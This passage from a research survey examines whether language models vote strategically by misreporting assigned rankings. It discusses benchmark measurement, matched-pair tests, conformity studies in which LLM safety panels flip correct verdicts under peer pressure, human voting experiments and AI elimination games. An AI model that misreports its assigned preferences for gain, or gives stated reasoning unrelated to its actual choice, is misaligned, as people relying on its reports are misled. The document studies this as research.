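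Ability and willingness may not be independent either. For example, a model might solve all of the easy elections when told to, but only 60% of the hard ones. If half the elections are easy, that makes 80% overall. Under the neutral prompt, it manipulates in 40% of the easy elections and never tries in the hard ones, which makes 20% overall. The formula still gives 25%, but the model's average willingness is 20%. The formula gives more weight to elections that the model is good at, so it overstates willingness when a model tries mainly in easy elections.

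Chance success can cause a larger error than any of these. A model that filled in its ballot at random under the neutral prompt would match the random voter's discovery rate of 22%, and the formula would give it a willingness of 27.5% even though it wasn't voting strategically.

Elections in which no misreport can benefit the voter help to detect misreports that are profitable only by accident. In the benchmark, about 24% of the random voter's misreports in manipulable elections are profitable (22.01 ÷ 92.76). Suppose the hypothetical model misreports in 40% of the non-manipulable elections, and misreports just as often and as randomly in the manipulable ones. Random misreports alone would then give it a discovery rate of about 9.5%. Subtracting this from its 20% discovery rate leaves 10.5 points, and lowers the estimate of willingness from 25% to 13%. If the model misreported in only 2%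 of the non-manipulable elections, the correction would be less than one point.

Lucky guesses can also inflate the estimate of ability. If the model guesses at random whenever it can't find a profitable ballot, a score of 80% means it can find one about 74% of the time, since 74% plus 22% of the remaining 26% is about 80%.

Comparing the two prompts election by election is safer than dividing two averages. Researchers can take the elections that the model solves with the goal stated and count how many of those it also manipulates without the goal stated. In the hypothetical case, the model would solve about 240 of the 300 manipulable elections with the goal stated, and the 25% estimate would have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. For a single voting rule, with 48 of 60 elections solved, the margin would be about 12 points.

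### A matched pair of elections

Ability and willingness are averages over many elections. A more direct test removes the opportunity to vote strategically and keeps nearly everything else the same.

In the earlier Borda election, the LLM voter's true ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, and burying *b* elects *a*. Ties go to *b*, then *a*, then *c*. If only voter 1's ballot changes, from *b*, *a*, *c* to *c*, *b*, *a*, the four ballots other than the LLM's give 3 points to *a*, 4 to *b* and 5 to *c*.

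| LLM voter's ballot | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (sincere) | 5 | 5 | 5 | b, on the tie-break |
| a, c, b | 5 | 4 | 6 | c |
| b, a, c | 4 | 6 | 5 | b |
| b, c, a | 3 | 6 | 6 | b, on the tie-break |
| c, a, b | 4 | 4 | 7 | c |
| c, b, a | 3 | 5 | 7 | c |

The LLM voter can no longer elect *a* with any ballot, so *b* is the best available result, and the sincere ballot already elects *b*. Burying *b* now elects *c*, the voter's last choice. The voter's ranking, the rule, the tie-breaking order, the wording of the prompt and the sincere winner are all unchanged. Four kinds of voter would behave differently across the pair.

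| Voter | Voter 1 casts b, a, c | Voter 1 casts c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Strategist | a, c, b | a, b, c |
| Always buries its second choice | a, c, b | a, c, b |
| Copies the other voters' combined ranking | b, a, c | c, b, a |

A strategic voter changes its ballot when the other ballots change, unlike a sincere voter. A voter that follows the crowd also changes its ballot, but toward whichever alternative is popular. A voter that habitually buries a rival, ranking it insincerely low, gets a perfect score in the original election, so only the changed election shows that it ignores the other ballots.

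The strategist's entry for the changed election is slightly too strict. The ballots *b*, *a*, *c* and *b*, *c*, *a* also elect *b*, and a cautious strategist might prefer *b*, *a*, *c* because it does so without a tie. A fairer test is whether the model buries *b* in the original election and casts any ballot that elects *b* in the changed one. A random voter would pass about 8% of the time (1/6 × 1/2), so a single pair of elections is weak evidence, but a few dozen pairs would be strong evidence.

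A model could still pass this test with a crude rule, by always ranking its favorite first and putting whichever rival leads on the other ballots last. In the original election *b* leads, so the model casts *a*, *c*, *b*. In the changed election *c* leads, so it casts *a*, *b*, *c*. A strategic voter would cast the same two ballots, but this model never worked out who would win.

A different change exposes this rule. Voter 1's original ballot is restored, and voter 3's changes from *a*, *b*, *c* to *c*, *b*, *a*. The four other ballots now give 2 points to *a* and 5 each to *b* and *c*, with *b* ahead on the tie-break. The rule again buries *b*, which elects *c* by 6 points to 5. A strategist that counted correctly would not bury *b*, because *a* can reach only 4 points and *b* is the best winner it can get.

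The benchmark draws its manipulable and non-manipulable elections separately, so they differ in many ways at once. Its oracle could instead generate matched pairs that differ in only one ballot. With three alternatives, each of the four other voters has five different ballots to switch to, so there are only 20 one-ballot changes per election. The oracle can check all of them for one that removes the opportunity to manipulate.

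### Comprehension checks and written reasoning

A model that can't work out who wins a Borda election can vote strategically in one only by luck. Researchers can test this by asking the model who wins under a given ballot. In the original election, *b* wins if the model votes sincerely, and *a* wins if it submits the ballot *a*, *c*, *b*. A model that overlooks the tie-break may answer that *a* wins under the sincere ballot. By that count, its favorite wins without any misreporting, so its sincere vote is not evidence of honesty.

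Five of the six possible ballots elect *b*, so a model that always answered "*b*" when asked who would win would be right 83% of the time but wrong about the only ballot that changes the outcome. These questions also belong in a separate conversation, because asking a model who would win if it cast *a*, *c*, *b* just before it votes comes close to telling it which ballot is strategic. A correct answer shows only that the model can work out the winner, which it may not have done when it voted.

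A model's written reasoning can help locate a mistake. If a model writes that *a* and *b* tie at 6 points and that *a* wins the tie-break, a reader can easily see the error. The reasoning can also mention burying or a duty to vote honestly, but that doesn't establish that either consideration produced the ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues warn that a model's wording can look strategic even when its calculation fails. Experiments on other kinds of choices have found that models' stated plans don't predict what they then choose.

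Asking for reasoning may also make a model better at voting strategically, because a model that writes out all six counts has a better chance of finding the profitable ballot than one that answers at once. Researchers who want to read the reasoning should therefore ask for it under every prompt they compare.

Researchers can use the matched pair to check a model's stated reasoning. If the model writes that burying *b* elects *a* in the original election and *c* in the changed one, and votes accordingly in both, that is fairly convincing evidence that it is voting strategically. If its explanation stays the same while the correct calculation changes, the explanation probably doesn't reflect how it chose its vote.

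### Do models simply follow the crowd?

An LLM voter reads four other ballots before it casts its own, and many experiments show models moving toward what others say. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), the choice had no right answer. The prompt listed the model's "friends" and the opinion each one supported. The opinions had meaningless names such as *k* or *z*, and the model had to reply with the one it wanted to support. The program swapped the names at random so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

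In groups of 50, the chance that a model chose *k* rose with the lead that *k* already had. For nine of the ten models, it approximately followed the curve

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is *k*'s lead as a share of the group, from −1 to 1, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0, the model picks either option with a probability of 50%. They used β = 3.75 to reproduce how quickly groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents reached agreement. At that value, the next agent would join a majority of 30 to 20 with a probability of about 82%.

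The majority force tended to weaken as groups grew, but simple counting tasks showed no major difference between models or between short and long lists. This comprehension check suggests that miscounting doesn't explain the pattern. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release on the version that *Science Advances* published in 2026, states that all ten models tended to follow the majority. But the preprint has one partial exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

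Neither opinion was better, so these models gave up nothing by following the crowd. An LLM voter has an assigned ranking that can conflict with the crowd's choice, so the experiment shows that the crowd influences models but not how strong that influence would be in an election. When the opinions were named "yes" and "no", the models favored "yes" so strongly that swapping the names could not remove the bias. Alternatives in a voting test therefore need neutral names that change from election to election, or a preference for a name could be mistaken for strategy.

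Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested models on questions that have right answers. Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a piece of text was safe, then judged it again after reading a message in which six invented peers all gave the wrong label. In a control condition, the peers abstained.

| Condition | Harmless items that the average model flagged as unsafe | Harmless items that a majority of the six models flagged |
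|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

The control is the part of the design most useful for a voting experiment. The error rate rose by 51 points when the peers expressed opinions, but it rose by 20 points even when they expressed none, so their opinions don't explain the whole increase. A test of LLM voters could include a similar control, in which the other four voters abstain.

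In the four models Hu and Qu tested this way, one wrong peer added about 12 percentage points to the share of correct "safe" verdicts that flipped, and six wrong peers brought that share to 96%. When a message contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched 75% of the time if the message said "unsafe" and 17% of the time if it said "safe". Among newer proprietary models, GPT-4.1-mini flipped on 8% to 20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and the later GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 12% to 58%, so the problem had not steadily declined with newer releases.

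These numbers probably overstate how much an LLM voter would follow the other ballots. The opinions of six peers are some evidence about the right answer in a safety judgment, but other people's ballots contain no information about the ranking that the prompt has assigned to the model. Research summarized in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also links conformity to the model's own uncertainty. A model that has just read its true ranking has little reason to be uncertain about it, though it may still be unsure how to vote, especially under a complicated rule.

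Hu and Qu also point out that their design doesn't separate the effect of social pressure from the effect of simply having an answer in the text. Voting researchers could test this by showing a model the same four rankings once as ballots and once as lists that don't count toward the result. A strategic voter would ignore the lists, but a model that copies rankings it has read would still shift its ballot toward them.

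Under plurality and Borda, two of the benchmark's rules, pure crowd-following can't be mistaken for successful strategy. Suppose a voter always ranks first whichever alternative leads on the other ballots. That alternative then wins. If the voter had voted sincerely, another alternative could have overtaken the leader only by getting more points from the voter's own ballot, which means the voter prefers it. The sincere result is therefore always at least as good for the voter, so following the leader is never a profitable manipulation. A model that voted this way would accumulate near misses and false manipulations, but its discovery rate would be zero under both rules.

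### How people vote in the laboratory

Economists and political scientists have faced the same problem with human voters for decades. They usually solve it by paying each voter according to which alternative wins, so the experimenter knows the voter's true ranking.

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, used a Borda election with three voters and four alternatives. Each ballot gave the alternatives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, from first place to last. The voters' true rankings were as follows.

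| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| A | a, b, c, d |
| B | b, a, c, d |
| C | c, b, a, d |

If everyone votes sincerely, *b* wins with 10 points to 9 for *a* and 8 for *c*. Voter A can elect *a* instead by ranking *d* second and *b* last, which leaves *a* with 9 points and *b* and *c* with 8 each. Voters B and C knew only their own payoffs. In some sessions voter A knew the others' preferences but not their votes, and in others voter A knew both.

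In two versions with different payoffs, 50% and 52.4% of those who could manipulate did so when voter A saw the others' votes. When voter A knew only their preferences, the rates were 11.1% and 16.7%. If ties are broken alphabetically, 5 of voter A's 24 possible ballots (21%) elect *a* against sincere opponents. People who had to guess the others' votes therefore manipulated less often than they would have by voting at random, which suggests that they were avoiding the risk.

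In each version where voter A could not see the other two voters' votes, 47% of voter A's ballots instead put *b* first, the alternative that was ahead among those two voters. Kube and Puppe attribute these ballots to caution. Putting *b*, voter A's second choice, first gives it 11 points to 8 for each of its closest rivals, so it is safe even if somebody votes oddly. In a questionnaire, most of the people who had moved *b* above *a* gave reasons of this kind. The ballots also looked like conformity, but almost nobody put *b* first when voter A could see the votes, and a wish to agree with others should not disappear when their votes become visible.

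An LLM voter might also put a popular alternative first out of caution. The benchmark shows the model every ballot, so caution has no value, and a model that still moved toward the leader would seem more likely to be following the crowd. If an experiment hid the ballots, the same behavior could reflect either caution or crowd-following.

Kube and Puppe also found that about a quarter of the voters who knew only their own payoffs voted insincerely. In extra sessions where nobody knew anything about the others, the rate among voters B and C hardly changed, so these voters were not defending themselves against a better-informed opponent. Some questionnaire answers suggested that participants felt they ought to do more than report their preferences because they were in an experiment. A model that reads a long description of an election could similarly tend to treat it as a puzzle that must have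 a clever answer. Its false manipulation rate under a neutral prompt would help reveal this.

A voter may also be following a rule of thumb. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009), 734 people voted in groups of about 21 or 63. Five candidates stood at fixed points on a line from 0 to 20, and each voter had a position on the same line. Each voter earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for every unit of distance between their position and the winner's. Each group held four elections in a row under the same voting rule and learned the results after each one.

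Blais and colleagues then compared each vote with the predictions of several theories, counting only the cases in which a theory predicted exactly one vote. This restriction can exclude many votes under plurality. If voters predicted everyone else's votes exactly, 59% of the votes could not have changed the result, so they would have been compatible with strategic voting whichever candidate they went to. Allowing for a small chance that somebody makes a mistake reduced this share to 26%.

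| Theory, under plurality | Correct predictions, election 2 | Election 3 | Election 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere voting | 55% | 49% | 45% |
| Strategic voting, allowing for a mistake | 64% | 75% | 87% |
| Vote for the better of the top two | 61% | 75% | 80% |

People clearly abandoned weak candidates as they gained experience. But under plurality, the strategic theory and the top-two rule almost always predict the same vote, so these results can't show whether anyone calculated their best vote or just followed the rule.

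Two-round elections can provide this evidence because strategic calculation and simpler voting rules sometimes predict different votes there. The candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. A voter at position 7 earns 19 if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the centrist at 10 wins and 13 if the candidate at 14 wins. The centrist would beat either of the other two in the second round, whereas a contest between those two would be a toss-up worth 16 on average. A strategic voter should therefore help the centrist reach the second round, even though the candidate at 6 is closer. Among voters at 7 or the mirror-image position, 13, for whom the strategic theory predicted a vote for the centrist, 80% voted for their favorite instead. A simpler rule, voting for whichever of the top three candidates the voter likes most, predicted votes in these elections much better than strategic calculation did.

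*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the votes of hundreds of people who had seen a poll. A rule of thumb that combined a candidate's popularity with its value to the voter predicted their votes significantly better than other models from the literature. An LLM could likewise respond sensibly to the other ballots without working out who would win, as the crude rule that passed the matched-pair test did.

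Blais and colleagues found that participants voting under instant-runoff ranked about nine in ten pairs of candidates in their true order of preference. They conclude that people vote sincerely when the strategic calculation is too hard. This is plausible, but they did not work out which strategic ballots were available under this rule, so the sincere votes could also have come from people who had nothing to gain from strategy or preferred to be honest. An LLM experiment can test these explanations better, because the oracle finds every profitable ballot and researchers can repeat the same election on the same model with the goal stated.

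## What have experiments with AI voters found?

Researchers have had AI systems vote on job candidates, city projects, tax plans and which player to throw out of a game. Each experiment described here covers only part of a full test of strategic voting, which would give a language model an assigned ranking, the other voters' ballots and a free choice between a sincere ballot and an insincere one that would get it a better result. The clearest evidence that a machine can learn to manipulate an election comes from small neural networks that don't process language.

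### Neural networks trained to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its output is close to what the trainer wants. They trained each network for one voting rule and one size of election. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and the eight voting rules included plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting.

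In each training election, a program drew a number for how much each voter valued each candidate. The network received one voter's values and a summary of how the electorate would vote sincerely. It then assigned a probability to every ranking the voter could submit (720 with six candidates). A second program, with access to the whole election, marked the rankings that would get this voter the best result, and training shifted the network's probabilities toward them. The networks trained for about 600 rounds on average, with 512 elections in each round.

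Holliday and colleagues then tested the networks on new elections, where each network cast the ranking it gave the highest probability. They measured its profit as the gain over sincere voting, divided by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. For a voter who values three candidates at 1, 0.6 and 0, a misreport that elects the first instead of the second gives a profit of 0.4. One that elects the last instead of the second gives a loss of 0.6.

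The networks never saw the ballots themselves. Each received one of six summaries.

| Summary | Content |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | How many voters rank each candidate first |
| Plurality ranking | The order of the candidates by that number |
| Margin matrix | For each pair of candidates, which one more voters prefer and by how many votes |
| Qualitative margin matrix | The same, with the margins ranked by size instead of counted |
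| Majority matrix | For each pair, only which candidate more voters prefer |
| Sincere winners | Who would win if everyone voted sincerely |

Borda was easy to manipulate, even for networks that knew only the majority matrix. Most attempts to manipulate instant-runoff voting failed, although an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot could gain more under it than under some of the other rules. Overall, the networks gained least under Minimax and Split Cycle, which, like Copeland, always elect the candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one.

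A little algebra helps explain the result for Borda. With n voters and m candidates, a candidate's Borda score is

score = ½ [n(m − 1) + the sum of its margins over the other candidates].

In the earlier Borda election, *a* beats *b* and *c* by one vote each when everyone votes sincerely, so its score is ½ (5 × 2 + 2) = 6. The same formula gives 6 for *b* and 3 for *c*. The LLM voter can subtract the 2, 1 and 0 points that its own ballot contributed, which leaves 4, 5 and 3 from the other four voters. These totals are enough to find the ballot that buries *b*. So under Borda, a voter with the margin matrix can vote strategically as well as one who sees all the ballots.

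Instant-runoff voting is harder to manipulate with limited information. The plurality scores show who drops out first but not where that candidate's votes go next. The margins show who would win a final round between any two candidates, but not which two will reach it. A network with only one of these summaries has to guess the rest. Still, networks that knew only the sincere winner achieved 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's profit.

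Lack of information seems to have protected instant-runoff voting from manipulation here. The LLM voter in the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues doesn't lack that information, so this result is weak evidence that a language model would find the rule hard to manipulate.

Two other findings probably carry over better. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, an ideal manipulator could gain more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain. The networks also gained most when the voters' values were independent and uniformly random, which makes every ranking equally likely, as in the benchmark. When Holliday and colleagues instead placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map, so that voters close together had similar preferences, even the best networks couldn't gain from manipulation under Minimax, Split Cycle or a third rule, Nanson. Tests with random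 rankings may therefore overstate the gain from strategic voting in a real committee.

These results don't measure willingness to misreport. The training marked the best ballots as correct and never penalized a misreport. When a misreport and the sincere ballot gave equally good results, both counted as correct, so the training did not favor sincerity. A language model has habits from its earlier training, including whatever it has learned about honesty, and normally hasn't had hundreds of thousands of practice elections.

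### A poll before the vote

In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) had 40 language-model agents play recruiters voting on whether to hire a job candidate. In a majority vote between two options, voters who know which one they prefer can't gain by voting insincerely, but most of these agents didn't know. Thirty-two wanted to hire the candidate only if she was qualified, and each had only a private impression of her, good or bad, to go on. Five always wanted to hire her and three never did.

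Voting theorists distinguish three ways to vote in this situation:

- An *informative* voter votes according to its impression, so a good impression means yes.
- A *sincere* voter chooses the option that looks better given everything it knows, as if it were deciding alone.
- A *strategic* voter also considers when its vote would matter, which is only when the other votes are almost evenly split, and asks what such a split would imply about the candidate.

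Sincere voting here means voting according to one's best guess. The agents had no ranking to report, so voting strategically doesn't mean misreporting one, unlike in the earlier sections.

The candidate had a 50% chance of being qualified. In one version, a qualified candidate made a good impression 80% of the time and an unqualified one 20% of the time. In the other, which Han and colleagues call biased, the figures were 80% and 60%, so most agents would probably like the candidate either way. Each group voted once or twice. When a group voted twice, the first vote was a poll whose totals everyone saw, and only the second counted.

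The agents were copies of GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. With the unbiased impressions, every group made the right decision every time. The table shows the share of right decisions with the biased impressions, over 50 votes per setting.

| Model | Description of the odds | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Exact percentages | 56% | 88% |
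| DeepSeek R1 | Vague words | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | Exact percentages | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Vague words | 52% | 50% |

The biased version can separate sincere from strategic voting. An agent with a good impression should put the chance that the candidate is qualified at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, so a sincere agent votes yes. If the other agents vote by their impressions, this agent's vote decides the result only when exactly 20 of the other 39 vote yes. Five of those 20 always vote yes, so 15 of the other 31 undecided agents must have had a good impression and 16 a bad one. That pattern is almost 900 times as likely with an unqualified candidate as with a qualified one. Even with its own good impression, the agent should then put the chance that the candidate is qualified well below 1%, so a strategic agent votes no.

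(If every undecided agent reasoned this way, the company would never hire anyone. That is roughly why Han and colleagues can prove that a single round like this one has no simple equilibrium, meaning no plain rule that all similar voters could follow without some of them wanting to change their votes.)

In one-round groups, DeepSeek R1 agents seem to have voted sincerely, without considering what it would mean for their vote to be decisive. The groups were right 56% and 52% of the time, close to the roughly 55% expected if all 32 undecided agents vote by their impressions. A group voting that way hires nearly every qualified candidate and about nine in ten unqualified ones. A group that rejected everyone would also be right half the time, but Han and colleagues report that these groups went wrong by hiring unqualified candidates. In the one-round answer printed in the paper, for example,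 the agent calculated a 33.3% chance that the candidate was qualified, predicted that she would get a majority anyway, and voted no because she was probably unqualified.

In the two-round vote, sincerity works much better. If everyone votes by impression in the poll, an unqualified candidate gets about 24 yes votes on average and a qualified one about 31. An undecided agent should then vote yes only if the poll shows at least 28. Groups that followed this rule perfectly would be right about 90% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 groups were right 88% of the time when given the exact percentages. One DeepSeek agent said that voting honestly in the poll would help the others, and it changed its vote in the second round after seeing only 14 yes votes out of 40. But this doesn't show that the agents would be honest when lying would get them a better result. Han and colleagues prove that voting by impression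 and then sincerely is close to an equilibrium in large groups, so a strategic agent has little reason to do anything else.

The poll did not help GPT-4o. It may have interpreted 24 yes votes out of 40 as support for the candidate, even though an unqualified candidate typically gets that many in the biased version. The overall success rates are not enough to confirm this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also old models now.

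Each agent's prompt contained a description of its beliefs about hiring and an instruction to work out its "best vote" within two minutes. There was no definition of "best", and no instruction to vote honestly or to try to get the result it wanted. Within each voting procedure, the only change Han and colleagues made in the wording was to the description of the odds. The drop from 88% to 78% when the odds were described vaguely could be due to chance across 50 votes.

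### Votes in games and debates

Other experiments give models a reason to vote against each other. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modeled on the television show *Survivor*, in which seven language models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they talk in private pairs, give speeches and vote to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. The best player, GPT-5.5, won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

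Some of the reasoning in the game logs is openly strategic. In the third round of one game, a player weighed three possible targets in what it called a "strategic calculation". To protect its ally, it voted against the player who connected the other members of a rival group. The plan failed because three of the five players voted against the ally. They said the ally's speech had dwelt on other players' alliances and offered no concrete standard. That may have been their honest opinion, but one of the three had also agreed with each of the other two not to vote against each other, so they could have been voting as a bloc.

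These votes can't be classified as sincere or strategic, because nobody assigned the players a preference ranking. Voting to eliminate a dangerous rival could help a player win, but it is also the sincere vote if the rival's removal is the player's first preference. Murphy doesn't print the players' instructions, so the effect of their wording is also unknown. The game had no explicit reward for winning, and Murphy warns that models might behave differently when more is at stake.

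Murphy's statistical analysis covers only the final vote. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than models from other developers were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, but smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero for those from Google, xAI and Anthropic. Since the labels were anonymous, the voters presumably responded to how a finalist wrote or played. The voters were already out of the game and choosing between two finalists, so voting against the one they preferred could not help that finalist win. The effect therefore looks like a preference or a bias, which a test of strategic voting would have to separate from strategy.

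*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) is a little more informative. Four competing models made proposals and voted out the worst contestant. Claude Opus 4 was usually voted out first and Grok 4 second, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. This roughly matched the models' order on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers. A model voting purely to win would have a reason to remove its strongest rival first. The models seem mostly to have removed weaker rivals instead, as they would if they voted on honest judgments of quality. This evidence is indirect, because a strong model might also be better at persuading the others not to vote it out.

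In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers elect a planner every year to set their taxes, after each candidate has published a tax plan. In one run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The two workers' votes were clearly self-interested, but not necessarily strategic. A worker that votes for the plan that leaves it richest is voting sincerely. But if each of the two would rather have governed itself, voting for its partner was strategic, like a Nader supporter voting for Gore. Each worker's ranking of the three candidates would show whether its vote was sincere or strategic.

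In some experiments, voters can't gain by voting strategically. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three models represent three constituencies, and each is told to maximize its own constituency's payoff. One of them makes a final offer, and all three vote on whether to accept it or take a fixed fallback. Under either majority or unanimity rule, a representative's sincere vote is always its best one. If its constituency gains from the offer, for example, it can never do better by voting no. The models can still bargain strategically over which offer reaches the vote.

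It is also hard to tell from elections of leaders whether LLMs vote sincerely or strategically, because voting for a generous leader can be both the honest choice and the self-interested one. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents facing a dilemma in which everyone gains from cooperation most often elected leaders whose assigned personality favored rewarding the group. On average, groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare than groups without leaders.

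### Ballot formats, list order and personas

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an older study, is useful mainly as a warning that other factors can also affect a model's vote. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on city projects in Zurich. The ballot listed 24 projects, and 180 university students had already voted on the same list. For each setting, 180 copies of a model voted in one of four formats: approve any number of projects, approve exactly five, distribute ten points among the projects, or rank the top five.

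Yang and colleagues compared the resulting orders of the 24 projects using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between ballot formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. If there are no ties, this means two formats put about 90%, 86% and 73% of all pairs of projects in the same order. Reversing the list lowered LLaMA-2's τ to −0.2, slightly below the level expected by chance. GPT-4's results changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing only the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the order.

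A project's place in the list didn't predict its popularity, so the models weren't simply favoring whatever came first. Each model gave convincing reasons for its votes, and the inconsistency showed only in the totals. If an experiment on strategic voting always lists the alternatives in the same order, researchers could easily mistake this kind of instability for a response to the election.

Personas also had a large effect. When the prompt described a student's interests, taken from survey answers, GPT-4's votes came closer to that student's, and the τ between its overall result and the students' result rose from 0.39 to 0.54. But GPT-4 gave more of its votes to the described interests than the students themselves did. An LLM voter might similarly follow an assigned ranking too closely, which would make it look more sincere than it is.

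The benchmark's convention is that a sincere approval voter approves the top half of its ranking, which would be 12 of the 24 city projects here. GPT-4 approved a median of 5. The students, who could approve as many projects as they liked, approved anywhere from 2 to all 24. These results are another reason to state the convention in the prompt, although a list of 24 city projects is very different from the benchmark's three to five abstract alternatives.

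Yang and colleagues did not test whether models misreport their preferences. The models had no assigned ranking of the projects, saw nobody else's ballots, and were prompted to make sure their votes reflected their preferences. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studies models that vote on behalf of people who abstain. It also examines how well a model represents someone, and finds that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

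### What models know about voting rules

In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) gave models 25 multiple-choice questions about voting and fair division in a single prompt. Many questions have several right answers, and a model gets the point only if it marks every option correctly.

| Model | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, two attempts | 17 and 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 12 each |
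| Grok and o3 | 8 each |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 |

The results date from February 2026, and the newest model included is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The list has no scores for later models, so it is out of date as a measure of what the best models know.

Even the weaker models did well on strategy-proofness, the topic that matters most here. Four questions about voting include a statement on whether rules can be strategy-proof, such as whether the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies with three candidates. Only two of the 44 judgments across the 11 attempts were wrong. GPT-5.1 failed to mark that the theorem applies with three candidates, and Mistral wrongly marked that it applies with two. The models lost most of their points on finer details, such as which methods for dividing seats among parties never take a seat away when the parliament grows.

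So these models had already learned that most voting rules can be manipulated. The quiz doesn't test counting votes or finding a ballot that gets the voter a better result, which take careful arithmetic more than knowledge of theorems.

### The experiments compared

| Experiment | Who assigned the preferences | Could misreporting pay? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holliday and colleagues | The researchers, as random values | Yes, in some elections | Profit compared with sincere voting |
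| Han and colleagues | The researchers, as a stated belief about hiring | No ranking to misreport, but voting against one's impression could pay in the one-round vote | How often the group decided correctly |
| *Agent Island* | Nobody | Not in the final vote; unclear in earlier rounds | Who won, and support for finalists from the same developer |
| *The Hunger Game Debate* | Nobody, though the models competed | Possibly, by voting out a strong rival | Who was voted out and who won |
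| *LLM Economist* | The simulation, through each worker's utility | Possibly, by backing an ally | Who governed, and each worker's utility |
| *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* | The researchers, as payoffs | Not in the final vote | Offers and votes under majority and unanimity |
| *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* | No assigned ranking of the candidates | Unclear | Who was elected, group welfare and survival |
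| Yang and colleagues | Nobody, or a persona based on a student's survey answers | Not tested | Consistency across formats and list orders, and similarity to the students' votes |

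## Do LLMs report their preferences truthfully in matching and auctions?

Few of the voting experiments gave a model both an assigned ranking and something to gain by misreporting it, but experiments on matching and auctions do provide both assigned preferences and a possible gain from misreporting. In a matching market, participants rank the schools or employers they want, and a fixed procedure assigns the places. In an auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to it and bids a price. Much like an LLM voter, a model in either position has assigned preferences, knows the rules and can misreport.

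Matching and auctions also have practical strategy-proof procedures, under which the truth is always a best report. Voting mostly lacks these. Researchers can compare a model's reports under these procedures with its reports under similar ones where a misreport sometimes helps. An honest model would tell the truth under both, but a strategic one might misreport where that helps. Since either model could tell the truth under a strategy-proof procedure, truthful reports there can't show which kind it is, however often it makes them.

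### Three ways to fill five jobs

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026). One of its markets, which shows how the procedures differ, has five job seekers, A to E, and five companies with one opening each.

| Job seeker | True ranking of companies | Company | Its order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 1 | E, D, A, B, C |
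| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | E, B, C, D, A |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | B, C, D, E, A |
| D | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 4 | D, A, C, E, B |
| E | 3, 4, 1, 5, 2 | 5 | A, C, B, E, D |

Under *deferred acceptance*, every job seeker applies to their first choice. Each company holds the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A company drops the applicant it is holding if a better one applies, and matches become final only when the rejections stop. Trying for an ambitious first choice doesn't hurt a job seeker's chances at their second choice, because they can still displace an applicant that company likes less. The procedure is strategy-proof for job seekers, meaning that none of them can get a better match by misreporting their preferences.

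The *Boston* procedure, once used for the city's public schools, works the same way except that every acceptance is immediately final. A job seeker rejected by its first choice may therefore find its second choice already taken.

In deferred acceptance, a company sometimes holds an applicant temporarily, rejects others because of it, and then rejects that applicant too. The *efficiency-adjusted* version finds these pointless holds, removes the company from that applicant's list and runs the procedure again. The applicant loses nothing and others may gain, but applicants can now sometimes get a better match by misreporting their preferences.

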